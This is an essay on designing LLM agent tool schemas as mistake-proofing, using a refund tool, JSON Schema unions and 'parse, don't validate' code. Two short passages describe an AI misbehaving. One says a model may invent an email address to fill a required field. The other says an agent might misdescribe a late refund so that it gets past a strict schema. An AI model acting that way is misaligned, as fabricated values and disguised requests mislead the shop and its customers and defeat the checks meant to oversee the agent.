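# Type Systems and Unrepresentable Illegal States as Mistake-Proofing for Agent Tool Schemas

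## Tool calls, schemas and mistake-proofing by shape

A tool call is a request from a language model to run a named function with stated arguments. Tool calls turn a text generator into an agent, a system that can look up records, edit files, send messages and move money. Each tool has a schema that describes the arguments it accepts, and a program can check a call against that schema before running it. Programmers have long relied on such checks. In a programming language, a type defines which values a variable may hold, and a type-checking compiler rejects a program that puts a word where a number belongs. Manufacturing engineers applied a similar idea with jigs and guide pins, and called it poka-yoke, Japanese for mistake-proofing.

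### How a model calls a tool

A language model produces only text, so another program has to carry out its actions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the usual cycle in its guide *How tool use works*. The developer's application sends the model the user's message and a list of tools. To use a tool, the model responds with the tool's name and a set of arguments. The application extracts the arguments, runs the operation and sends the result back with the conversation so far. The cycle repeats until the model answers without calling a tool. Claude receives only a tool's schema, including any descriptions the developer wrote, and the results of earlier calls, never the code behind the tool.

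The arguments usually travel as JSON (JavaScript Object Notation), a text format that pairs field names with values. Most tool schemas use JSON Schema, a companion format for describing the structure of JSON data (Wright and Andrews, *JSON Schema*, 2026). The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside systems, requires each tool's input schema to be a valid JSON Schema object (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026).

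Suppose a shop gives its customer-service agent a tool for refunds, and a developer writes the definition quickly:

```json
{
  "name": "refund_order",
  "description": "Refund an order, fully or partly",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": { "type": "string" },
      "full":     { "type": "boolean" },
      "amount":   { "type": "number" },
      "notify":   { "type": "boolean" },
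      "email":    { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "full", "notify"]
  }
}
```

A string is any piece of text, and a boolean is either true or false. The fields `amount` and `email` are optional, since the list of required fields omits them. A customer writes that one item in order A-1043, worth 20 dollars, arrived broken, and the model responds with this call:

```json
{
  "name": "refund_order",
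  "arguments": {
    "order_id": "A-1043",
    "full": false,
    "amount": 20,
    "notify": true,
    "email": "kim@example.com"
  }
}
```

The call is well formed, meaning the tool schema accepts it. The schema would reject a call with `"full": "no"`, because a string is not a boolean, or a call without an `order_id`. The call is also correct if it does what the task requires, with the right tool, target and values.

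It would also accept calls the shop never intended. A call that sets `full` to true and `amount` to 20 passes, although it requests both a full and a partial refund. So does a call that turns on customer notification but gives no address. A misspelt field passes too, because JSON Schema allows unknown fields unless the schema sets `additionalProperties` to false. A call with `"amuont": 20` therefore counts as a partial refund with no amount and an extra field. Loose schemas like this refund tool's are common. JSON Schema can express a rule such as "an amount only when the refund is partial", but according to the Agentic AI Foundation, the Model Context Protocol did not allow the full JSON Schema vocabulary until its July 2026 revision. Before then, the more complex conditional rules often stayed in the tool's description or the application's checks.

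A schema has no effect until some program applies it. The Model Context Protocol requires servers to validate all tool inputs, which happens after the model has finished writing the call. A model provider can also apply the schema while the model is still writing, using constrained decoding to block any text that would violate it.

### Poka-yoke and the contact method

Shigeo Shingo, an engineer who helped create Toyota's production system, developed poka-yoke in the 1960s. Robinson (1997) describes its origin in *Applying Mistake-Proofing to Software*. In 1961, workers at the Yamada Electric plant were assembling a small switch with two push-buttons and a spring under each, and they sometimes forgot a spring. Managers told them to pay more attention, but the problem kept coming back. Shingo then had each worker first lay two springs on a small dish. A spring left on the dish meant one was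 missing from the switch, and the fault disappeared.

The dish is based on a distinction between errors and defects. *A Brief Tutorial*, by Grout and Downs, quotes passages from Shingo's 1986 book in which he says that people will always make errors. An error becomes a defect only when nobody catches and corrects it in time. The devices that catch errors can be very simple. Shingo's *Zero Quality Control* gives 112 shop-floor examples, most of which cost less than $100.

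Shingo grouped the devices by what they detect. Fixed-value methods check a number, as the dish does with its two springs, and motion-step methods check that a worker follows the steps in order. The contact method detects a wrong part by its physical shape, size or position. Chase and Stewart (1995), in *Mistake-Proofing*, describe a typical case, a jig that holds a part under a drill. Many parts look symmetrical, so a worker can easily load one backwards. Guide pins prevent this because they meet their holes only when the part faces the right way, so a backwards part will not go all the way in. A fully inserted part closes small limit switches on the jig and connects the power, so the machine cannot run on a part that does not fit.

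A tool schema does the same job for a call. The field names and types correspond to the pins, the function behind the tool to the drill, and the validator to the limit switches, since the validator lets the function run only when the arguments fit. A shape check is any check that looks only at the names, types, allowed values and combinations of the arguments. It doesn't use information about the customer or the conversation, so it takes little enough computation to run on every call.

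Robinson applied the idea to software long before agents existed. Hewlett-Packard was translating the menus of its desktop software for eleven foreign locales, and the test team could not read the languages. The team left the content of each menu, such as whether "Fermer" is the right French for "Close", to the language experts and wrote short scripts to check the structure. Each keyboard shortcut, for example, had to be a single character that appeared in its own menu label and was unique within the menu. The scripts found 311 mistakes in 1,200 menus. Robinson points out that they could not establish that a menu worked, because that required running the application. He saw the same limit in the original dish, which he compared to a crude form of syntax checking. It ensured a spring under each button but would not have caught a spring of the wrong height.

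### Where the analogy weakens

A drilling fixture checks the actual piece of metal that will be drilled, but a schema checks only a description of an action, not the order, customer or money involved. For example, "A-1043" and "A-1034" have the same form in the `order_id` field, so if both orders exist, you can't tell from the string which one the customer complained about.

Factories face a similar difficulty. *Mikiharu Aoki's "All About Poka-Yoke in Toyota Factories" (2012)*, Baudin's review of a book by a Toyota veteran, discusses a device that tells products apart by their outer dimensions and uncovers only the bins of parts that belong to each. It works for car engines, which differ in size. It fails for computers, because manufacturers build many configurations into the same chassis, so a factory has to use bar codes or radio tags and a computer system that looks them up. Order numbers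 are like the computers, because telling the right one from the wrong one requires a lookup, which a check of form alone does not perform.

*What Is Mistake-Proofing?*, the opening chapter of a book on preventing errors in health care, uses the psychologist Donald Norman's distinction between slips and mistakes. A slip is a right intention carried out badly, while a mistake, in Norman's narrow sense, is a wrong intention. According to the chapter, Shingo's devices work better on slips because a designer can build a barrier only against departures from an intention known in advance. An engineer making a jig knows where the hole must go, but the developer of the refund tool cannot know which order a customer will ask about, so the schema has to accept any order. The schema can reject "twenty" where a number belongs, but it will usually accept the call if the model has chosen the wrong order.

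Rejecting a tool call can also do more harm than rejecting a part on the shop floor. A part that doesn't fit the jig is in the wrong position, and the worker turns it round, but a call that doesn't fit the schema may be the right action in the wrong notation. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) compares two scorings of the same test episodes, one that rejects off-schema calls and one that executes each as the action it decodes to. In the most extreme case, one model using a set of tools merged into a single tool, executing the calls raised the success rate by 69 percentage points. In some other settings, rejecting the call and letting the model retry did better. Even so, a schema that departs far from the calls a model tends to write can reject good actions along with bad ones.

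### The absolute-path case

The term poka-yoke entered agent design in December 2024 with *Building effective agents*, Anthropic's guide for developers by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang. An appendix on tools tells developers to "poka-yoke your tools", which means changing the tools' arguments so that mistakes are harder to make.

Schluntz and Zhang give an example from an agent they built for SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents resolve real issues from software projects on GitHub. The agent's tools accepted relative file paths such as `src/utils.py`, which point to different places depending on the current directory. The model made mistakes with these paths after the agent had moved out of the project's root directory. They changed the tool to always require absolute paths, which give the full location from the top of the file system, and they report that the model used this method "flawlessly".

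The change removed one error, in which a relative path no longer pointed to the intended file because the agent had changed directories. Under the old rule, a correct relative path and a stale one could be the same string, so no check of the path's shape could tell them apart. Under the new rule, every relative path is invalid, and on the Unix-like systems where such agents commonly run, a tool can reject it because it lacks a leading slash. Many other errors remain possible. An absolute path can point to the wrong file or to no file, and the agent can still make a bad edit to the right one. The evidence is also thin. Schluntz and Zhang give no error counts from before or after the change, and "flawlessly" describes how one agent handled one kind of argument.

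Anthropic's September 2025 follow-up, *Writing effective tools for agents*, advises developers to enforce expected inputs with strict data models and to name parameters unambiguously, such as `user_id` rather than `user`. A strict data model rejects invalid calls, while a clearer name only makes a correct call more likely. A `user_id` parameter that accepts any string will still accept "Jane".

### Three ways for a call to fail

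A malformed call violates the schema. If the model writes `"amount": "twenty"`, the validator rejects the call, no refund takes place, and the error message can name the invalid field.

A well-formed call can also fail when it runs. The order may not exist, the amount may exceed what the customer paid, or the payment service may be down. The Model Context Protocol proposal *input validation errors as tool execution errors*, since adopted, gives the example of a flight-booking tool that needs a departure date in the future. A JSON Schema can check that the text is formatted as a date, but it cannot compare the date with today's. According to the proposal, the coding tool Cursor typically sent dates in 2024 when the user had given only a day and a month, and it repeated the same call three times because the error message reached the application but not the model. The protocol now has servers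 report such errors in the tool's result, and advises applications to pass them on so that the model can correct the call.

The remaining failure is a well-formed call that runs but does the wrong thing. For example, an agent refunds order A-1034 when the customer meant A-1043. Both orders exist, so the refund goes through and the tool reports success. Anthropic found a milder case after launching Claude's web search tool, when Claude was needlessly adding "2025" to its search queries. Any text is a valid query, so every search ran, but the results were worse. Anthropic fixed the problem by improving the tool's description.

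Whether a bad value causes an error or passes without one depends partly on the service behind the tool. In *SilentProbe*, Li and Guo (2026) sent deliberately altered requests to live commercial services. When a request broke a constraint that the schema stated in machine-checkable form, the service returned an error in all 111 cases. When the constraint appeared only in the written documentation, 44 of 61 requests failed silently, so an agent could not distinguish a search that matched nothing from one the server could not interpret. Li and Guo also examined 721,320 parameters in published descriptions of web services and found that only 15.2% declared any machine-checkable constraint and 7.5% declared an enum, a fixed list of allowed values.

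Existing catalogues of agent errors do not sort them into these three failures. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of research on how agents fail, reproduces seven recurring types of tool-use error from ToolScan, a 2024 study by Kokane and colleagues. A check on the form of a single call can catch invented function names, wrong argument types and invalid formatting, as well as wrong argument names if the schema forbids unknown fields. It can catch a wrong argument value only where the schema restricts the values allowed. It cannot catch the other two types, too few calls and needless repeats, because they are errors of number and sequence. Shingo would have assigned those to his fixed-value and motion-step methods. The list does not give frequencies, however, and the value of a tool schema depends on how many of the wrong calls agents make are malformed, how many fail when they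 run, and how many run and do the wrong thing.

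## Designing arguments so that contradictory calls cannot be written

A developer can make more wrong calls malformed by designing the arguments so that a contradictory call has no valid form. Programmers use the term "illegal state" for a combination of values that has no valid meaning in the domain. The quickly written refund schema accepts several illegal states, including a full refund with a partial amount.

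### Minsky's maxim and the contact example

The advice to "make illegal states unrepresentable" comes from Yaron Minsky of the trading firm Jane Street. He gave guest lectures at Northeastern and Harvard in spring 2010 on programming effectively in ML, a family of languages with strong type systems. A programmer who follows the advice chooses data types that cannot express a forbidden combination of values, so nobody has to remember to check for it.

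The usual illustration comes from *Designing with types*, Scott Wlaschin's series about the F# programming language on the site F# for Fun and Profit. A business requires every contact to have an email address or a postal address. A type that requires both would exclude people who have only one, while a type that makes both optional would allow a contact with neither. Wlaschin instead uses a tagged union, a type made of several named variants, each with its own fields, where a value is always exactly one variant. His union has a variant for each case the rule allows: email only, post only, or both. Because no variant represents a contact without an address, such a contact cannot be written.

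Counting the possible values shows why this works. spookylukey's *Make illegal states unrepresentable*, written for Python programmers, explains that you multiply the number of values each field can take to count a record's values, but add the number in each alternative to count a union's. A record of three booleans has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 values, while a union of a boolean and a type with three values has 2 + 3 = 5. Every flag or optional field added to a record therefore doubles the number of combinations, whether or not the new ones mean anything. Wlaschin's two optional addresses gave four combinations when the business needed only three.

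### Listing the illegal combinations

Redesigning a tool starts with listing what should be impossible. The Elm Radio podcast episode *Make Impossible States Impossible* (2020) recommends building a truth table of the possible states, marking the invalid rows, and writing a type that allows only the valid ones.

The refund tool has two flags, `full` and `notify`, and two optional fields, `amount` and `email`. Each flag is true or false and each optional field is present or absent, which makes 2⁴ = 16 combinations. Each flag governs one optional field, so a table of four rows covers both pairs:

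| Flag | Optional field | `full` with `amount` | `notify` with `email` |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | absent | Full refund | Illegal: a notice with no address |
| true | present | Illegal: both full and partial | Notice to that address |
| false | absent | Illegal: partial, but no amount | No notice |
| false | present | Partial refund of that amount | Illegal: an address but no notice |

Each pair has two legal rows, so 2 × 2 = 4 of the 16 combinations are legal. If a call has an address but no notice, the model has probably made a mistake in either the flag or the address. The tool can't determine which, so ignoring the address could be wrong.

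Finding the rules is the hard part in a larger tool. Many agent tools wrap existing web services and inherit their rules about which parameters can go together. In *Specification and Automated Analysis of Inter-Parameter Dependencies in Web APIs*, Martin-Lopez, Segura and colleagues (2020) draw on their earlier review of 2,557 operations in 40 commercial services, including YouTube, PayPal and Google Maps. They found 633 such rules, in 34 of the 40 services but only 9.7% of the operations. OpenAPI, the common format for describing such services, could not express these rules, so developers explained them in prose.

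Their seven kinds of rule make a useful checklist. The last column below gives a schema design that fits each kind.

| Rule | Share of rules found | Example | Schema design |
|---|---|---|---|
| One parameter requires another | 35% | GitHub: `content_id` needs `content_type` | A variant that contains both |
| At most one | 18% | YouTube: four search filters that exclude each other | A union with a variant for "no filter" |
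| Exactly one | 17% | Last.fm: an artist's name or ID | A union with a variant for each |
| Arithmetic or comparison | 17% | Twitter: `max_id` not below `since_id` | Usually a separate check |
| All or none | 6% | Yelp: latitude and longitude | One optional object with both required |
| A mixture of these | 4% | Stripe: a trial end date needs exactly one of two other fields | Nested unions |
| At least one | 3% | Google Places: `query`, `type` or both | A union with a variant for each allowed combination |

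By this count, structure alone can express about five in six rules. The arithmetic rules usually need code because JSON Schema has no keyword for comparing one field with another.

### Deleting fields and replacing flags

Some contradictions become impossible when the model has fewer fields to fill in. OpenAI's *Function calling* guide advises developers not to make the model supply arguments the application already has. If the customer has already picked an order from a menu, the guide suggests a `submit_refund()` tool with no parameters. The application's code adds the order number, so the model cannot choose the wrong order. This works only if the application has the value. If a customer writes in about one of five recent orders without picking it from a menu, the model still has to identify the order.

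A developer can also delete a field that repeats another. The OpenAI guide gives the example of `toggle_light(on: bool, off: bool)`, which allows a call to turn a light on and off at once, when one boolean is enough. For the same reason, a developer could remove both flags from the refund tool, since the presence of an amount could mean a partial refund and the presence of an address could mean a notice. All four combinations of the two optional fields would be legal, and the schema would be shorter.

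The drawback is that the shop would then refund the whole order if the model forgot the amount. Under the old schema, the same mistake produced `"full": false` with no amount, a contradiction that a rule in the application could have caught. Removing a redundant field prevents the contradiction but also removes the evidence of a mistake, so it suits actions where mistakes do little harm, such as switching on a light, better than payments.

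A tagged union removes the contradictions and still requires the model to choose explicitly. The `refund` argument becomes either `{"kind": "full"}` or `{"kind": "partial", "amount": 20}`. The `notice` argument becomes either `{"kind": "none"}` or `{"kind": "email", "address": "kim@example.com"}`. The partial variant requires an amount, so a call that omits it is now malformed. Wlaschin adds that such a type documents itself, since anyone who reads the list of cases can see the business rule. In a tool schema, the list also provides that rule to the model.

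Unions make the input more complex by putting the amount one level deeper in the JSON, and models do not handle every structure equally well. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* tested this on tools that each combined all the functions of a domain, writing the same arguments in flat, nested and union form. No form was safe for all nine open-weight models compared, and the nested form lowered every model's success rate by 19 to 73 percentage points. A refund tool with two small unions is far simpler than those merged tools, so the losses may not carry over, but a developer should compare the old and new versions on real requests before switching. Anthropic's *Define tools* page suggests a partial remedy for nested inputs, which is to attach example arguments to the tool definition. This adds roughly 100 to 200 tokens for a complex object.

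### Enums and unknown fields

An enum can also replace a string that should hold one of a few values. In OpenAI's weather example, `units` must be `celsius` or `fahrenheit`. Without the enum, the model might write "C", "centigrade" or "metric", and the tool's code would have to infer the unit. The model can also see from the enum which options exist.

An enum helps only if the set is closed. Suppose the shop adds a `reason` field with the values `damaged`, `late` and `wrong_item`. None of these fits a customer who received a duplicate order, so a model that must choose one will record something false unless the list includes a value such as `other`. Order numbers are also unsuitable for an enum because the list changes with every sale. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* guide limits a schema to 1,000 enum values in total.

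Allowing unknown fields, which let the misspelt `amuont` through in the old refund schema, is worse in a union because it lets contradictory calls back in. The full variant has no `amount` field, but `{"kind": "full", "amount": 20}` would still match it, since the validator would accept `amount` as an unknown field. Each variant therefore has to set `additionalProperties` to false.

The usual argument against forbidding unknown fields is that programs change at different times. If one service starts sending a new field before a strict receiver is updated to accept it, the receiver rejects every message that contains the field. This is less of a problem for tool schemas, because applications usually send the current definitions to the model with each request. The risk remains where an application stores definitions or replays old calls.

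### The refund tool before and after

The old schema described the refund and the notice with four separate fields:

```json
"full":   { "type": "boolean" },
"amount": { "type": "number" },
"notify": { "type": "boolean" },
"email":  { "type": "string" }
```

The new definition has two unions in their place:

```json
{
  "name": "refund_order",
  "description": "Refund an order, fully or partly",
  "inputSchema": {
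    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": { "type": "string" },
      "refund": {
        "anyOf": [
          {
            "type": "object",
            "properties": {
              "kind": { "type": "string", "enum": ["full"] }
            },
            "required": ["kind"],
            "additionalProperties": false
          },
          {
            "type": "object",
            "properties": {
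              "kind":   { "type": "string", "enum": ["partial"] },
              "amount": { "type": "number", "exclusiveMinimum": 0 }
            },
            "required": ["kind", "amount"],
            "additionalProperties": false
          }
        ]
      },
      "notice": {
        "anyOf": [
          {
            "type": "object",
            "properties": {
              "kind": { "type": "string", "enum": ["none"] }
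            },
            "required": ["kind"],
            "additionalProperties": false
          },
          {
            "type": "object",
            "properties": {
              "kind":    { "type": "string", "enum": ["email"] },
              "address": { "type": "string" }
            },
            "required": ["kind", "address"],
            "additionalProperties": false
          }
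        ]
      }
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "refund", "notice"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The keyword `anyOf` requires a value to match at least one of the listed schemas. Here it can match only one, because the `kind` values differ. Two refund variants and two notice variants give four combinations, all of them legal. The new schema also requires a positive amount, so a refund of minus 20 dollars no longer passes.

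The unions are inside the `refund` and `notice` fields partly because OpenAI's strict mode, which applies constrained decoding to the arguments, does not accept `anyOf` at the top level of a schema. Strict mode alone would not have fixed the old version, because it requires the model to write every field and represents an optional field by allowing null. The model would have written `"amount": null` instead of omitting the amount, and the same 16 combinations would have remained.

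The new schema still allows many wrong refunds. The agent can refund order A-1034 when the customer meant A-1043. It can choose a full refund when the customer wanted 20 dollars back for one broken item, enter 200 instead of 20, or enter more than the customer paid. It can also refund the same item twice or send the notice to a stranger's address.

A union doesn't turn every contradictory call into a correct one. A model that wrote `"full": true` with an amount of 20 may just have filled in one field too many, and the union fixes that. But it may have misinterpreted the request. In that case it will pick one of the two variants, possibly the wrong one, and the call will look normal.

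### One tool or several

When operations need different arguments, a developer can also give each its own tool. The shop could offer `refund_in_full`, which takes no amount, and `refund_in_part`, which requires one. The agent then chooses between tools instead of variants, and the schemas stay flat.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, once had a tool whose calls could contradict themselves. According to Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026), the developers wanted Claude to ask users better questions, so they added a list of questions to the tool that Claude used to present a finished plan. A single call then contained both a plan and questions about it, and the user's answers might conflict with the plan. This confused Claude. The developers eventually built a separate tool for questions, which pauses the agent until the user answers.

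Model providers nevertheless warn against having too many tools. OpenAI suggests fewer than 20 at the start of a turn, and Claude Code has about 20, with a high bar for adding another. Anthropic recommends grouping related operations such as `create_pr`, `review_pr` and `merge_pr`, which handle proposed code changes, into a single tool with an `action` parameter. It says that having fewer tools makes it easier to select the right one.

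*Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* reports evidence against merging tools too broadly. Putting all of a domain's functions into one tool lowered success by a median of 19 points across nine open-weight models. Splitting tools did little harm, even with more than ten times the original number of functions. This only partly conflicts with Anthropic's advice, which is to group related operations, not whole domains. The study also found that merging related functions worked better than merging random ones. It did not test Claude, but the two commercial models it tested had the most trouble with schemas that exposed a large catalogue, which supports some caution about catalogue size.

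Models may also choose between similar tools by their order in the list. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) offered models two email tools that were identical except that one had an optional CC field. When the request did not mention copying anyone, the models chose the tool listed first in 81% to 100% of trials. A customer who writes only "I'd like a refund" gives a model just as little reason to prefer `refund_in_full` to `refund_in_part`, so the order of the list might determine how much the customer gets.

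An `action` parameter works well when the operations take the same arguments. When they don't, a flat combined tool allows illegal combinations again, such as a request to merge that includes review comments, and the developer needs either a union or separate tools. Unions scale better if a tool has several independent choices. Splitting the refund tool by both refund and notice would produce four tools, and a third two-way choice would make eight.

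### Constructive and predicative data

Hillel Wayne's *Constructive vs Predicative Data* describes two ways to keep bad data out. In the predicative approach, the programmer starts with everything the data structure can represent and uses predicates, or true-or-false tests, to select what is valid. In the constructive approach, the programmer writes rules that build only valid values. The old refund schema would be predicative if it had a check for its 12 illegal combinations, while the version with two unions is constructive.

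Both versions of the refund tool could accept the same four combinations. The predicative version lets the model fill in contradictory arguments and then rejects the call. The constructive version's schema has no way to express the contradiction, although a model can still write an invalid call unless constrained decoding blocks it.

Wayne calls the constructive approach "sound but not complete", meaning that it builds only valid values but may miss some. His example is two-digit numbers that contain a nine. Picking a number from 90 to 99 always gives a valid answer, but it produces only 10 of the 18 because it leaves out 19, 29 and so on up to 89. A tool designer can make the same mistake. If the shop adds text messages and the `notice` union offers a choice of none, email or text, every choice is valid, but a customer can't choose both email and text. A predicate would exclude that combination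 only if somebody had written a rule against it.

Some rules cannot be enforced by how a type is constructed. Wayne explains that these are rules that added data can make false. "This record has a date" stays true whatever else you add to the record, and a type can guarantee it by requiring a date field. But "This record does not have both a date and a time" can become false, because two records that each satisfy it may break it when merged. He calls such rules nonmonotonic, and they include most negations, such as "the password may not contain your username".

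Disjoint sets have the same difficulty. In Wayne's example, a user has a set of favourite people and a set of blocked people, and nobody may be in both. Two separate lists cannot guarantee this, because each can be valid alone and still overlap with the other. Wayne's solution is a dictionary that gives each person a single status, favourite or blocked. A tool schema cannot always use this solution, because the dictionary's keys are people the developer doesn't know in advance, and OpenAI's strict mode accepts only field names listed in the schema. Strict mode would allow a list of person-and-status pairs, but the same person could then appear twice.

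Limits on sums are hard to enforce in a schema because each part can be valid on its own. One payment service in the Martin-Lopez study lets up to four businesses own a merchant account, provided their shares do not exceed 100%, but individually valid shares can total 130%. A refund divided among several items has the same problem if the amounts together must not exceed what the customer paid. Changing the fields sometimes helps. A booking tool that takes a start time and a positive duration, instead of a start and an end, cannot receive a booking that ends before it begins. If a tool takes both the individual amounts and their total, removing the total field and computing the total in code prevents a mismatch. But changing the fields cannot enforce the refund limit, because the schema does not contain the amount the customer paid.

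Constructions also become awkward as rules accumulate. In Computer Things' *Making Illegal States Unrepresentable* (2020), a newsletter draft of the essay, Wayne adds requirements to Wlaschin's contact example. His version has three types of phone number, contacts without an email address need more of the other details, and some people must set a secret question. The six optional fields have 64 combinations, of which 34 are legal on a plausible reading of the rules. Nobody would want to write 34 variants, and even a clever grouping would be hard to change later, whereas a function that tests the rules needs only a few lines.

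Wayne still prefers constructive data where feasible and expects most systems to mix the two. Inside Java (2024), the site of Oracle's Java team, similarly recommends modeling the data precisely, representing either/or situations as alternatives instead of mutually exclusive fields, and using run-time checks only for what remains. In the refund tool, the unions prevent contradictory calls, and the application's code compares the amount with the payment.

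### When reality breaks the model

Some programmers think the maxim does harm. Avdi Grimm, responding to a talk by Wlaschin, says that users inevitably try to do legitimate things the designers did not foresee. The software rejects and discards their input, so they find a way around it. He describes a workplace terminal covered in sticky notes that explain how to fool the program, including which fields to fill with fake data. He also points out that business transactions often arrive piecemeal, so an incomplete record may have to wait days or weeks for someone to review it. He proposes an email address type with two variants, valid and invalid, that both keep the text, instead of a type that holds either a valid address or nothing.

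Agents can produce fake data as well. OpenAI warns that a model always tries to follow the schema, so it can invent values when the input doesn't fit. If a customer wants a notice but has given no address, a required `address` field can lead the model to make one up.

Sean Goedecke, in *'Make invalid states unrepresentable' considered harmful*, objects on different grounds. He argues that a domain model is only a model, and that customer-facing software will eventually have to break it. He describes an app marketplace where every app passes from draft to review to publication. Later, the company wants to publish its own apps without review, or engineers have to reverse the mistaken rejection of an important partner's app. Adding a formal transition for each exception makes the design convoluted, so he would let staff move an app between any two states. He notes that GitHub and Zendesk, where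 he has worked, deliberately avoid foreign keys, the database constraints that stop a record from pointing to one that does not exist. Google likewise dropped required fields from a later version of its Protocol Buffers message format.

Goedecke says constraints make a system easier to reason about, and he likes type signatures and fixed database schemas. His concern is with constraints that are hard to undo. An engineer can delete a line of validation code, but changing a rule built into a large database may require a difficult migration. Most tool schemas are fairly easy to change. A developer can add a variant to the refund tool and the model will receive it on the next request, with no stored records to convert. The schema becomes harder to change once other companies' software depends on it.

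Wayne's distinction between invalid and undesirable data resolves much of the remaining objection. Invalid data should never exist, whereas undesirable data is a legitimate state that somebody needs to deal with, and dealing with it is often the purpose of the program. In Wayne's example, a user who has not yet supplied a required emergency contact may be barred from the service, but the company still wants to save their other details.

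A tool's schema should exclude calls that have no clear meaning, such as a full refund of part of the price. It should still let the agent request a refund 40 days after purchase, even if the shop's policy allows only 30, because the meaning of that request is clear. The application can then apply the policy or pass the request to a manager. If the schema made late refunds impossible to request, the agent might describe the case as something else to get it through, much like the workers with the sticky notes.

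An unfinished request can also have its own type. Inside Java separates registered users, who must have an email address, from unregistered users, who don't need one yet, and the newsletter code accepts only registered users. A shop could likewise give its agent a permissive tool for saving a refund request and a strict one for paying the refund. Mill (2025), in a reply to Goedecke with the same title, recommends a similar division for whole programs. A flexible outer layer accepts almost anything and converts it into strict objects, a step called parsing. The ordinary 95% of requests go to the program's core, and the rest take another path or go to a human.

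A looser type is better when the developer cannot list the valid cases, when those cases change faster than anyone will update the schema, or when a wrong call does little harm. For example, a free-text search may return poor results, but the agent can read them and search again, whereas a strict query format could prevent a useful search. Newer, more capable models may also need less structure than older ones did. Claude Code originally gave Claude a to-do list to keep it on track, but Anthropic found that later models stuck to the list even when they should have changed course. The developers replaced it with a tool that lets the model alter and delete its tasks.

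## Parsing the arguments before acting on them

The redesigned refund schema has no valid form for a contradictory call. But a call that passes the check is still plain JSON and looks the same as it did before, so later code has to either trust that an earlier function checked it or check it again. Programmers in typed languages avoid this choice by converting the input, as they check it, into a type that only checked data can have.

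### The non-empty list

*Parse, don't validate* (2019), an essay by the Haskell programmer Alexis King, explains the practice with a function that returns the first element of a list. The function has nothing to return if the list is empty. One fix is to let it return either an element or nothing, but then every caller must handle the "nothing" case, even when the list cannot be empty. In King's example, a program reads a list of configuration directories, stops with an error if the list is empty, and later takes the first directory. The later code still needs a branch for an empty list. King fills that branch with an error message to the effect that this should never happen, but it could happen if somebody removed the earlier check.

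The other fix is to accept only non-empty lists. King uses a type called `NonEmpty`, which consists of one element plus an ordinary list that may be empty, so taking the first element always works. The program converts the list once, where it reads the setting. If a programmer later removes the conversion, the types no longer match and the program does not compile.

King compares two functions, given here in Python instead of Haskell:

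```python
def validate_non_empty(items: list[str]) -> None: ...
def parse_non_empty(items: list[str]) -> NonEmpty: ...
```

The validator and the parser both stop with an error if the list is empty. Otherwise, the validator returns nothing, and the rest of the program still has an ordinary list. The parser returns a `NonEmpty`, so the type records that the list isn't empty. King uses "parser" broadly, for any function that turns less structured input into more structured output or fails.

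Programmers can also forget to call a function that only checks its input. Another of King's examples is a list of key-value pairs in which no key may appear twice. If the checking function returns a dictionary, which cannot hold a key twice, and the later code accepts only a dictionary, programmers can't skip the check. The same conversion can catch a person who appears twice in a list of favourite and blocked people, provided it fails on a repeat instead of keeping the last entry.

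### Checks scattered through the code

Momot, Bratus and colleagues call the opposite habit "shotgun parsing" in *The Seven Turrets of Babel* (2016). The programmer scatters input checks through the code that does the work and hopes that one of the checks will catch each bad input. When a late check rejects an input, the program has already acted on part of it, and the program's state is hard to predict.

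A carelessly written refund function might look up the order, mark it as refunded, email the customer, and only then compare the amount with the payment. If the amount is too high, the function stops with an error before any money moves, but the shop's records already show a refund and the customer has an email promising one. A database can undo its own changes if the developer grouped them into a transaction, but nobody can unsend the email. An agent may make this worse by retrying with a corrected amount. The second call either fails because the order is already marked as refunded or succeeds and sends a second email.

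Momot and colleagues looked for input-handling faults in the 47 vulnerabilities reported in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, between January 2015 and June 2016. They estimated that better input-handling design would have prevented 35 of them. They attributed 13 mainly to shotgun parsing, because a separate validation stage would have kept the invalid input out. These figures rest on the researchers' own judgements, and attackers deliberately probe OpenSSL, so the proportions may not apply to agent tools.

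King's remedy is to divide the program into a parsing phase and an execution phase, so that invalid input can cause a failure only in the first. The execution phase can still fail, for example if the payment service is down, but in fewer ways.

### The order of work in a tool server

For a tool server, this division leads to five steps: parse the JSON, check it against the schema, convert it to domain types, resolve references such as order numbers, and only then cause effects. Domain types represent things in the shop's business, such as a partial refund, instead of bare text and numbers. The core of the refund tool could look like this:

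```python
@dataclass(frozen=True)
class FullRefund:
    pass

@dataclass(frozen=True)
class PartialRefund:
    cents: int

def parse_refund(data) -> FullRefund | PartialRefund:
    if data["kind"] == "full":
        return FullRefund()
    cents = data["amount"] * 100
    if cents != int(cents):
        raise InputError("refund.amount: use at most two decimals")
    return PartialRefund(int(cents))

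def refund_order(raw_json, session):
    # 1. Parse the JSON
    data = json.loads(raw_json, parse_float=Decimal)
    # 2. Check the schema
    check_schema(data, REFUND_SCHEMA)
    # 3. Convert to domain types
    refund = parse_refund(data["refund"])
    notice = parse_notice(data["notice"])
    # 4. Resolve references
    order = find_order(data["order_id"], session)
    payment = plan_payment(order, refund)
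    # 5. Cause effects
    pay(payment)
    send(notice, payment)
```

In the first step, `parse_float=Decimal` keeps amounts exact. Without it, Python would calculate 19.99 × 100 as slightly less than 1999, and the tool would reject a valid amount.

A library usually carries out the schema check, and the Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) sets some rules for it. A schema can refer to another schema by its web address, but servers and clients must not fetch these addresses automatically. They should reject a schema with an unresolved reference, because accepting any value for the missing part would silently disable the check. The protocol also recommends limiting schema depth or validation time, since a malicious schema could tie up the validator. It recommends setting `additionalProperties` to false even for a tool without parameters, such as `submit_refund()`.

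After the third step, no function needs to ask whether an amount accompanies a full refund, because `FullRefund` has nowhere to put one.

The fourth step reads from the shop's records but changes nothing. `find_order` fails if the order does not exist or belongs to someone else, and `plan_payment` fails if the refund exceeds what the customer paid. King would still count this as parsing, because a program may parse in several passes and use one part of the input to interpret another, as long as it doesn't act on any of it before the last pass.

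The fifth step can still stop halfway if the payment succeeds but the email fails. The function pays first because a missing email harms the customer less than a missing refund.

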